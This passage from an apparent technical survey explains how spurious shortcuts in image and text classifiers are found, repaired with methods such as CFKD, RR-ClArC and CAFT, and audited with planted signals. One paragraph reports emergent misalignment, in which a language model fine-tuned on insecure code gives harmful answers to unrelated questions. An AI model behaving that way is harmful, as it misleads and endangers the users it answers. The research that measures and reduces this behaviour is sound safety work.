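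CFKD therefore combines the search for a spurious feature with its removal. Nobody has to name the feature or sort the data into groups, and the method can work even if the rare groups are empty. It needs a good image generator and a teacher with time to judge the generator's output. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes the first version, which showed the teacher pairs of images on a web page with buttons for the verdict.

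Both requirements matter in practice. On a tumour classifier with 55.3% average group accuracy, CFKD reached 78.7% with the generator Bender and colleagues preferred. With three others it reached 55.3%, 48.4% and 50.8%, which is no improvement in one case and a decline in the other two. On a simple task involving the brightness of a square, a teacher who gave random verdicts reduced the classifier to chance accuracy, which shows that the gain there came from the teacher's judgment and not just from having more images. The team tested a human teacher only on that task. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) combines CFKD with a newer generator and allows a clustering-based approach to replace the human teacher.

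### A comparison with eight counterexamples per group

The most direct comparison of these repairs is *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender published in April 2026. It applies RR-ClArC, CFKD, DFR, P-ClArC and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) to the same faulty classifiers. Bender helped develop CFKD, and the CFKD results include the figures from the 2025 paper, so the study isn't independent evidence for that method.

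The study uses five image datasets:

- *Squares* asks whether a small square is dark or bright. The spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- *Smiling* asks whether a celebrity is smiling. The spurious feature is the opacity of a watermark that the researchers added.
- *Blond* asks whether a celebrity has blond hair. The spurious feature is gender.
- *Camelyon17* asks whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. The spurious feature is the colour of the image, which differs between two hospitals.
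- *Follicles* asks whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow. The number of cell layers determines the answer, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so size is the spurious feature.

Delzer and Bender made two versions of each dataset except Follicles, for a total of nine settings. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class fit the spurious pattern, as in the two-hospital example. In the asymmetric version, 98% of the images in one class have the same value of the spurious feature, and the other class is evenly split. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, so each rare group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles has 1,507 images and keeps its natural imbalance, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

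Validation accuracy can be misleading under these conditions. In the symmetric setting, the tumour classifier scored 99.0% on the validation images, but on balanced test images its average group accuracy was 55.3% and its accuracy on the worst group was 9.2%. The table gives average group accuracy on the test images before and after each repair, with the best result in bold.

| Setting | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
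|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | **92.4** | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | **86.6** | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | **87.2** | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
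| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine settings and RR-ClArC in two. On the symmetric tumour task their average accuracies were close, at 78.7% and 81.3%, but RR-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy to 68.7% and CFKD raised it to only 45.9%. The classifier retrained with CFKD was still wrong about more than half of the images in one group.

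On the asymmetric tumour task, neither method improved average accuracy. CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while RR-ClArC raised it to 54.9%. Group DRO, which doesn't use the model's internals, raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender examined CFKD's generated images and couldn't find out why it had lowered accuracy. The images looked plausible, but judging whether an altered tissue sample is realistic takes a pathologist's training.

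The comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, the researchers refitted the last layer on images from the original training set, using only 32 in most settings. The classifiers had usually memorised these images already, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it came within 1.2 points of CFKD. The two methods effectively tied there, because the smallest group in that test set has only about 12 images, and one more correct answer in that group would raise the average by about two points.

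Individual figures are also uncertain. On the symmetric tumour task, DFR starts from 55.3% in both studies but reaches 71.9% in Bender and colleagues' 2025 paper and 63.2% in the 2026 study, a difference of 8.7 points. CFKD leads by more than that on the symmetric versions of Squares and Smiling. Its other leads are smaller, as is the gap between RR-ClArC and CFKD on the tumour task, so repeating the study could change the order of the methods in those cases.

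Choosing the settings for each repair also introduced error. When a rare group has only two validation images, getting one more right raises average group accuracy by 12.5 points. Follicles had larger groups, but the researchers still used the validation images to choose a P-ClArC model that scored 76.6% on the test set, when the same settings with a different kind of concept vector would have scored 81.1%. RR-ClArC is more prone to this problem because it has more settings to choose, and small changes to them can drastically change its results.

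### Labels and teachers that an auditor may not have

In the table, every method except CFKD received the true group labels. Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the labels with SpRAy, which groups similar attribution maps. They got usable labels in only five of the nine settings: both versions of Squares, symmetric Smiling, asymmetric Camelyon17 and Follicles. One sentence in the study lists symmetric Smiling among the failures, but the study's results and its discussion of SpRAy show that the asymmetric version failed instead.

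Even the usable labels contained many errors. On Smiling, 30 unsmiling faces were labeled as having a bold watermark, but only six of them had one. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the boundaries between groups by hand, already knowing which feature they wanted to find. With labels from SpRAy, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on Follicles, down from 72.5% before any repair. P-ClArC was more robust and improved the average in all five settings.

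Some of SpRAy's failures would interest an auditor still searching for candidate spurious features. On the tumour images, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some samples and happened to appear in only one class. On the hair-colour images, it often grouped faces by background colour. These could be additional, unintended shortcuts. They don't help a developer who needs to know which hospital each sample came from, but they suggest that a classifier repaired for one spurious feature may have others.

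CFKD avoids group labels, but its teacher was a second model that Delzer and Bender had trained on data with groups of equal size to stand in for a human expert. A real auditor wouldn't have such a model, and a developer with enough balanced data to train one could train the classifier on them directly.

The simulated teacher may also have taught the classifier more than how to avoid the shortcut. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD improved classifiers even when the training data had no spurious correlation. They attribute this to other, unknown spurious features, but a teacher trained on better data could also have corrected ordinary mistakes. The other methods had no comparable source of information about the task.

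A human expert could take over, but they might have to give as many as 4,000 verdicts for a dataset of 1,000 images, because the study generated four counterfactuals for each training and validation image. The results support CFKD as a way to use an expert's knowledge when counterexamples are scarce, but they don't show how well it works when a pathologist is tired or disagrees with a colleague about some of the images.

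### Keeping a language model from learning the feature

Developers of language models often *fine-tune* a general model, which means training it further on a narrower task. If they know beforehand which features the model shouldn't use, they can try to prevent the shortcut instead of repairing it afterwards. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed a method for this called *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT). The developer uses an interpretability tool, such as an SAE, to find directions that represent unwanted concepts, and ablates them throughout fine-tuning. The ablation works like P-ClArC's projection, but sets the position along each direction to zero instead of to its normal value. The finished model runs without the ablation. Like SHIFT, CAFT needs a person to recognise the unwanted directions but doesn't need counterexamples.

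A model with one activation for the tag and one for the lesion shows why this can work. Training adjusts the weight on the tag in proportion to the tag's activation, which the ablation holds at zero, so the weight keeps its starting value. If that value is 0, the model still ignores the tag once the ablation ends, but if it is 3, the shortcut that the model already had would return. CAFT is therefore better suited to preventing a new shortcut than to removing an old one.

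Casademunt and colleagues tested CAFT on three fine-tuning tasks. One involved *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. CAFT reduced such answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. The retraining step in SHIFT didn't make the classifier rely on gender again, but Marks and colleagues left the ablation on afterwards, so their result doesn't show what would happen if it were removed.

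Missing a direction is a greater problem when the developer ablates during training than when they ablate afterwards. Suppose they ablate the direction for hospital A's tag but miss the one for the fine texture that the hospital's scanner leaves in the image. A model that has already been trained may make little use of the texture, because the tag was easier to learn. But if the developer ablates the tag during training, the model learns to rely more on other features that predict the label, and the texture may be easier to learn than the lesion.

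## Checking the repair without shifted data

A developer who has removed hospital A's tag from a model still has only the two hospitals' scans to test it on. The shortcut works on those scans, so a successful repair will often lower the test score.

### Why the best validation score can pick the biased model

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. In the two-hospital example, that is the version that reads the tag. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains that a spurious feature can be the better predictor when it is less noisy than the intended feature.

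*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a set of composite images that shows how large the effect can be. Each image has a car on an urban or country background, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The model has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time.

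An unrepaired network had an ordinary accuracy of 97.6%, but only 28.4% on images where neither the background nor the object matched the car. Group DRO, with labels for both features, lowered ordinary accuracy to 91.6% and raised accuracy on the mismatched images to 75.2%. A developer choosing by ordinary accuracy would have kept the unrepaired network. But a drop in ordinary accuracy isn't evidence of a good repair either. A method that discards images until all groups are the same size had an ordinary accuracy of 71.1% and scored 64.8% on the mismatched images, both worse than group DRO. Li and colleagues could see these differences because their validation and test images were balanced, which makes them shifted data.

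Average group accuracy is a better guide, but it requires group labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes *feedback accuracy*, an alternative from CFKD's developers. It is the share of CFKD's altered images on which the expert agrees with the model's new answer. If a radiologist agrees on 300 of 1,000 altered scans before the repair and 900 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The measure depends on the expert's judgment and on which features the generator changes.

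A developer without such an expert can at least avoid using a misleading score to choose a model. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) fixed the training schedule in advance and always kept the final model.

### Two patients or three hundred edits

Group labels don't help much when a group is tiny. With two validation examples, as in the rare groups of the April 2026 study, a group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Suppose one repaired model classifies 80% of sick patients from hospital B correctly and another classifies 50% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the better model scores higher on two such patients only 56% of the time. They tie 33% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 11% of the time.

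Edited pairs can provide a much larger sample. The auditor pastes hospital A's tag onto a scan that lacks it and compares the two diagnoses. If the tag changes the diagnosis on a share $p$ of scans, the chance of seeing no change in $n$ independent pairs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

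If none of 300 pairs changes, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. If one pair changes, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The 300 pairs must come from 300 different scans that nobody used to design or choose the repair. The edits also have to work: when Alavi used an image generator to replace backgrounds, only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background. If 30% of the auditor's edits succeed, the 300 pairs contain 90 useful ones, and the limit is about 3.3%. Someone should therefore inspect a sample of the edits. If they inspect 50 and find no fault, the upper limit on the share of faulty edits is 5.8%, the figure Alavi reports for two kinds of edit.

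The limit applies only to the edited feature, so a test with three hundred pasted tags provides no evidence about the texture that a scanner leaves in an image.

### Repeating the reliance test

The auditor should first repeat the test that exposed the shortcut, such as the spurious score. Counting changed labels can miss a remaining shortcut if other features outweigh the one being edited. Alavi trained five networks to tell cats from dogs in images with eight planted features, including a coloured border and a tint. In three of the five, changing one feature at a time and counting changed labels revealed none of the planted features. Measuring how much the score changed revealed all eight.

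For example, suppose the animal and the eight planted features each add 1 to the score when they support the label and subtract 1 when they don't. If all nine support the label, reversing one planted feature lowers the score from 9 to 7 without changing the label.

The baseline must be a harmless edit of the same kind as the edit being tested. Alavi first compared each edit with small pixel-level changes, and the test raised a false alarm on 10 of 30 harmless edits. The false alarms disappeared when Alavi instead compared each edit with a placebo, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. Alavi introduced this comparison after seeing the false alarms, so it still needs a test on new cases.

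### Whether the activations still contain the feature

Next, the auditor trains a new probe to detect the tag in the repaired model's activations, because retraining may have moved the information to a direction the old probe would miss. This requires scans with tags pasted on regardless of diagnosis. In the original two-hospital data, a probe that detected only the lesion, with 95% accuracy, would still identify the hospital about 93% of the time, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the model still represents the tag.

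If the developer retrained the model, a probe that still finds the tag is only a warning, because a model can represent a feature without using it. The same result is more serious if the developer edited the activations to delete the feature. It is reassuring if a linear probe can't find the tag, but a nonlinear one still might.

The auditor should also probe the layers after the edit, because information can bypass it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran classifiers on pairs of images with and without a visual cue, such as a background. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without it. If the class score is $z$ with the cue, $z_0$ without it and $z_l$ after the replacement at layer $l$, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes is

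$$W_l = \frac{z-z_l}{z-z_0}.$$

Suppose the score is 5 with the tag and 2 without it. A replacement that lowers the score to 2.3 removes 0.9 of the difference, and one that lowers it only to 4.7 removes 0.1. Wang and Lu found that traces of the cue began to spread beyond its original location while the replacement still worked, and that the replacement lost most of its effect in later layers.

The paper's title says classifiers keep using cues "after they are removed", but the experiment removes the cue from only part of one layer. Erasing the cue from the image itself removes its whole effect by definition. The result is a warning about repairs that change only the tag's corner in a late layer. It doesn't show that subtracting a direction everywhere in the layer would fail.

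### Whether the intended feature still works

A model that labels every scan "healthy" would pass the reliance test. Something similar happened when Alavi retrained a bird classifier on edited photographs and deliberately made some of the edits faulty by swapping the bird but keeping the old label. When at least 20% of the edits were faulty, a model trained to ignore both the background and a watermark simply predicted the more common class.

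The auditor should therefore also change the intended feature and check that the answer changes with it. When Alavi edited only the backgrounds during training, the classifier's answer changed to match a swapped bird 90% of the time. When 5% of the edits were faulty, it did so only 18% of the time.

Drawing a realistic lesion is harder than swapping a bird, so a simpler check for chest scans is to paste the tag onto a random half of the held-out sick scans and a random half of the healthy ones, then measure accuracy separately for each label. The tag then carries little information about the diagnosis, so accuracy depends much more on the lesion. A large drop in accuracy could mean a projection removed part of the lesion's direction along with the tag's.

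Low accuracy after a repair could also mean that the network never learned the intended feature. In a version of the cat-and-dog experiment with four planted features, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to only 19.0%. Retraining the whole network on edited images raised it to 71.3%, close to the roughly 73% achievable using the animals alone.

### Costs that fall on some groups

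A small change in average accuracy can hide large changes within groups. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) trained a small network on 1,000 portraits to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. They treated earrings as the spurious feature and compared models with and without access to it.

| Group | Share of images | Accuracy using earrings | Accuracy without earrings |
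|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| **All** | 100% | **83.5%** | **82.5%** |

The average fell by one point, while one group gained 25.8 points and another lost 10.9. In a separate experiment on detecting toxic comments, removing identity terms lowered accuracy by 40 points on toxic comments containing "gay" and raised it by 19 points on harmless ones. Some of the 40-point loss may reflect bad labels, since annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

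Khani and Liang show that removal can hurt even when the spurious feature adds no information. Suppose the right answer is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Training that favours small weights gives

$$\hat y_{\text{with } s} = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2, \qquad \hat y_{\text{without } s} = 2z_1 .$$

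If $\alpha$ is 2, the model that uses $s$ is exactly right, and removing $s$ harms every group in which $z_2$ varies. If $\alpha$ is −2, removing $s$ helps those groups. We can't tell from the single training example which case applies.

More training data narrowed the gap in their experiments, and unlabelled data also helped. They had the original lipstick model label 50,000 more portraits, then trained a model without the earrings feature on them. Average accuracy recovered to 83.2%, but accuracy for people wearing both lipstick and earrings reached only 85.2%, so the average can recover even when some groups don't.

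### Searching again for a replacement

Removing one shortcut can make another more harmful. Li and colleagues repaired the UrbanCars network with labels for only one of its two spurious features. For group DRO, the table shows how many points accuracy falls below ordinary accuracy when a feature doesn't match the car.

| Labels used for the repair | Background doesn't match | Object doesn't match | Neither matches |
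|---|---|---|---|
| None, unrepaired | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Repairing one feature more than doubled the loss from the other. When the method that discards images used only the object labels, the background loss became 3.9 times as large, reaching 60.2 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that the repair increases the model's reliance on the other shortcut. Alavi shows that the same pattern can appear when this reliance stays the same. Suppose the car contributes 1 point, the background 3 and the object 2.5, each counted as negative if it points to the wrong label. If only the object is misleading, the total is 1 + 3 − 2.5 = 1.5, and the model is right. Without the background, the total is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and the model is wrong. The object's weight hasn't changed, but the background no longer offsets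 it. If the background and the object are both misleading, removing the background raises the total from −4.5 to −1.5, which fits the smaller losses in the last column.

Removing one feature can also actually increase a model's reliance on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from the lipstick model, its accuracy under the least favourable earrings setting fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. The model makes new mistakes under either explanation, but an auditor can tell the two apart by measuring how far editing the remaining feature moves the score before and after the repair.

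Alavi's experiments reproduce the effect. In bird photographs with two spurious features, removing the background's influence lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, although worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. In the images with eight planted features, removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading. The paper is a recent preprint, and AI tools helped draft its proofs and run its experiments, but its results follow the same pattern as the earlier UrbanCars results.

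*MiMu* (2025) found a related interaction. Models relied strongly on backgrounds and weakly on watermarks. Adding watermarks to the training images reduced their reliance on backgrounds, so removing the watermarks might increase it again. The evidence from ordinary ImageNet training is weaker. Training on varied backgrounds raised one measure of watermark reliance from 30 to 36 points, but that measure uses 50 test images, so the difference is three images.

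Targeting all the known features together can avoid the problem. Li and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each kind of edit and combined them, which reduced all three UrbanCars losses to 5.9 points or less. An auditor who doesn't know all the features has to repeat the original search on the repaired model. In one of Alavi's runs, the search found the watermark only after the background had been dealt with.

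### An acceptance rule

The auditor should set the limits before testing and reserve scans that nobody uses for the repair. For each edited feature, the auditor records the number of pairs, the share of faulty edits in an inspected sample, the number of changed labels, and the average movement of the score beside that of a placebo. The record also includes each group's size and its accuracy before and after the repair. The repair passes if it meets four conditions:

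1. For each known spurious feature, no label changes in 300 working pairs, and the score moves no more than it does under the placebo.
2. A new probe can't detect a feature that the developer deleted from the activations. If the developer retrained the model instead, a successful probe leads to further reliance tests.
3. With tags pasted at random, accuracy for each label stays above the agreed limit, and no group loses more than the agreed amount.
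4. A new search finds no spurious feature that moves the score more than the placebo does.

The 1% limit is a choice. A hospital that reads 10,000 scans a year could still have up to 100 diagnoses a year that depend on the tag.

Alavi also gives a way to turn these records into a limit on the error rate for correctly edited scans. If the ordinary error rate is at most $e$, the share of changed labels at most $c$ and the share of faulty edits at most $d$, the limit is

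$$e + \frac{c}{1-d}.$$

With values of 5%, 1% and 5.8%, the formula gives about 6.1%. It assumes that the person or program checking the edits doesn't favour scans that are easy for the model. In Alavi's bird experiment, the limits were 7.8–8.9% and the measured rates were 1.6–1.8%.

The auditor lists what hasn't been tested: every feature nobody edited, every combination of edits nobody tried, and every hospital that supplied no scans. More analysis of the same scans can't fill all of these gaps because, as Alavi notes, two causal explanations can fit the same data but differ on which feature will remain reliable elsewhere.

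## How often the methods detect planted shortcuts

An auditor can follow every step described so far and still miss a shortcut. Nobody can count these misses on ordinary models, because there is no complete list of the shortcuts those models contain. If audits of 100 hospital models find eight shortcuts, those may be all that exist, or there may be 80. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) note in *Right for the Wrong Reason* that ordinary test scores are little help. Shifted data would expose only the missed shortcuts whose link to the label breaks in that data.

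To count both kinds of audit error, researchers plant a shortcut. They add a tag to the training images of one class, confirm that the resulting model relies on it, and train another model on the same images without the tag. An audit gives false reassurance if it finds nothing wrong with the first model, and a false alarm if it reports a tag shortcut in the second.

Methods may not detect natural shortcuts as often as planted ones. Researchers usually plant a signal that matches the label perfectly and keep only models that rely on it heavily. A natural shortcut may match the label less often and be spread across the whole image, like the signs of which hospital took the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied. This probably makes natural shortcuts harder to find. But a person may recognise water behind a waterbird more readily than an arbitrary stripe.

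Planting a tag can also affect more of a model than the researchers intended. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a chest X-ray model that produces a picture for each diagnosis, showing the features it uses to make that diagnosis. Its developers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of patients with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The text appeared clearly in the picture for cardiomegaly and faintly in the one for oedema, a build-up of fluid. The developers attribute this to a correlation between the two conditions. Researchers who assumed that the shortcut did not affect the oedema diagnosis would have wrongly counted the faint text as a false alarm.

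### Three signals in X-rays and dog photographs

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. They planted three signals: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The model's tasks were to sort hand X-rays into five stages of growth, grade knee X-rays for arthritis, and classify photographs of ten dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

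The team used the spurious score to check that the biased models relied on the signal and the normal ones did not. They trained five models of each kind and compared their attribution maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they took 0.2–0.4 to mean weak visual similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high.

They used this index in four comparisons:

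- The *known-signal* measure compares the biased model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high score is good.
- The *unknown-signal* measure takes an image without the tag and compares the biased model's map with the normal model's. Adebayo and colleagues treat a high score as a failure, because an auditor who sees only untagged images would notice nothing odd about the biased model.
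- The *false-alarm* measure takes a tagged image and compares the normal model's map with the biased model's. A high score is bad, because the normal model then appears to use the tag.
- A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map of a tagged image with the ideal map. A high score is again bad.

The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image.

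| Measure and signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Unknown signal, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
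| False alarm against the ideal map, tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

When the image contained the tag, the biased model's maps highlighted it fairly well. They barely highlighted the blur, even though the auditor in this comparison knew where to look. Results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag, and the pattern was broadly the same in the knee X-rays and dog photographs.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which scores a model's sensitivity to named concepts. When they included the planted signal among the concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of the biased and normal models did not differ significantly for any signal. Unlike the attribution maps, TCAV gave no false alarms.

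ACE collects concepts from image patches automatically, without anyone having to name them. However, the programs that cut up the images isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples the team tried, and they did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The last method ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test image, the biased model's top-ranked images included more tagged ones, so an auditor who already suspected the tag could confirm it. A common quality check for this method, the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image, was misleading. This share rose in the biased models because the tag appeared in only one class, so an auditor relying on it could have judged the biased model to be the better one.

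### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge the dog classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told only some participants that the model might use spurious signals. Each participant saw the model's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. The table shows the median ratings.

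| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Biased model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Biased model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led unwarned participants to reject the biased model conclusively. Among warned participants, only the TCAV group rejected it conclusively, with a median of 2.

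Among people who had received no warning, all three explanations still lowered the median rating for the biased model from 4 to 3, and the study reports these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model kept its median of 4, so these participants doubted the biased model somewhat more than the normal one. The influential training images lowered both ratings equally, which suggests that they made people generally more cautious.

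A one-point difference is small in this study, because warned participants who saw only the predictions and no explanation rated the biased model a point higher than the normal one. A median of 3 is also the middle of the scale, and a developer eager to release the model could easily ignore it.

### Whether the similarity scores measure detection

The user study is better evidence than the similarity scores for the claim that explanations fail when the signal is unknown. The unknown-signal score measures how similar the biased models' maps are to the normal models' maps on images without the tag, and a high score is supposed to mean failure. For tagged models, the three ordinary gradient methods scored only 0.32–0.42 across all three datasets, which is mostly weak similarity on the study's own scale. By the logic of the measure, an auditor might therefore have noticed something wrong. Only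 guided backpropagation's scores, at 0.64–0.75, clearly support the claim.

A low similarity score doesn't prove that the maps reveal the tag, because two normal models trained from different random starting points might also score 0.37. The team trained five models of each kind and could have compared the normal ones with each other, but the study's tables don't include such a result. In a real audit, the auditor also has no normal model to compare against and must judge from one model and its maps whether something is wrong.

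The blur results raise further doubt about the unknown-signal measure. On hand X-rays, every method's unknown-signal score was lower for the blur than for the tag, which would mean that an unknown blur is easier to detect than an unknown tag. But the known-signal measure shows that the maps barely capture the blur.

The evidence on false alarms has a similar problem. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient map scored 0.76 for similarity to the ideal tag-only map, while the biased model's scored 0.71. Taken literally, these scores imply that the normal model used the tag more than the biased model did, even though it ignored the tag. Both maps may instead have scored high because they are mostly dark, like the ideal map, and the index rewards this. The false alarms may be real, but the index can't measure how often a person would raise one.

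### Information in the maps that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, made a related criticism and proposed another measure. They built two sets of artificial heatmaps for a biased and a normal model: ideal ones that marked exactly what each model used, and ones that were pure noise. The ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 on the unknown-signal measure and the noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished perfect explanations from useless ones.

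This demonstration may not apply directly to the original figures, because Adebayo and colleagues found that two images of random noise had a similarity below 0.001. The index evidently depends on how the noise and the images are scaled, so the 0.996 can't be used to correct the hand X-ray scores. The demonstration does show that a similarity score can't be interpreted without a baseline.

To get an *explainer divergence score*, researchers train a second classifier, the detector, to look at one explanation and say whether it came from a biased or a normal model. The score is the detector's accuracy on models it has never seen, and 0.5 is chance. The idea comes from information theory. If $P_b$ and $P_n$ are the distributions of explanations from biased and normal models, the lowest possible average loss of the detector is

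$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}(P_b, P_n),$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 bits if the two distributions are identical and 1 bit if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because their detectors were rarely good enough to reach this limit.

The researchers used three signals: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind.

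| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the 3D scenes, the detector identified biased models almost perfectly from heatmaps of images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues say these heatmaps show nothing obvious that a person could use, and conclude that explanations often contain information about a shortcut in a form people can't perceive.

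The result doesn't yet give an auditor a usable tool. The detector learned from 140 models already labelled as biased or normal, and the biased ones all used the same signal as the models in the test. The signal was unknown only in that nobody pointed it out in the image. An auditor who could plant the right signal in 70 models would already suspect it, and could test for it more easily by adding it to some inputs and checking whether the predictions change. A detector trained on many different signals might recognise a new one, but this experiment didn't test that.

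Even a detector that did transfer would need high accuracy to be useful. Suppose ten of 100 models have a shortcut, and the detector correctly classifies 80% of those ten and 80% of the other 90. It would flag eight models with a shortcut and 18 without one, so only eight of the 26 flagged models, or 31%, would have a shortcut.

### Planted words in text

Detection is simpler to count in text, because a saliency map scores each word separately and researchers know which words they planted. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues used two collections of film reviews and one of comments labelled toxic or not. They added examples containing artificial words, such as "#0" and "#1", that determined the label. In some versions one word was enough. In others the word counted only if another artificial word was present, or the label depended on the order of two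 words.

The team confirmed that the models used these words by testing them on examples where only the planted words predicted the label. The models scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The shortcut lowered ordinary test accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the usual test score would have given a developer little sign of it.

Bastings and colleagues measured how many planted words appeared at the top of each map. If the shortcut has $k$ words, $T_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring words in example $x$, and $G(x)$ is the set of planted words, then

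$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|T_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k},$$

where $D$ is the set of test examples. A map that puts one of two planted words in its top two scores 0.5 on that example.

The table gives the range across the datasets for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The row for integrated gradients uses the baseline that worked best for each network. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output.

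| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 variations | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

No method was best for both networks. Gradient size found nearly all the planted words in BERT but usually only one word of each pair in the LSTM. Gradient times input was perfect on single words in the LSTM but poor in BERT. An auditor who chose a method because it had worked on another network could easily have missed the shortcut.

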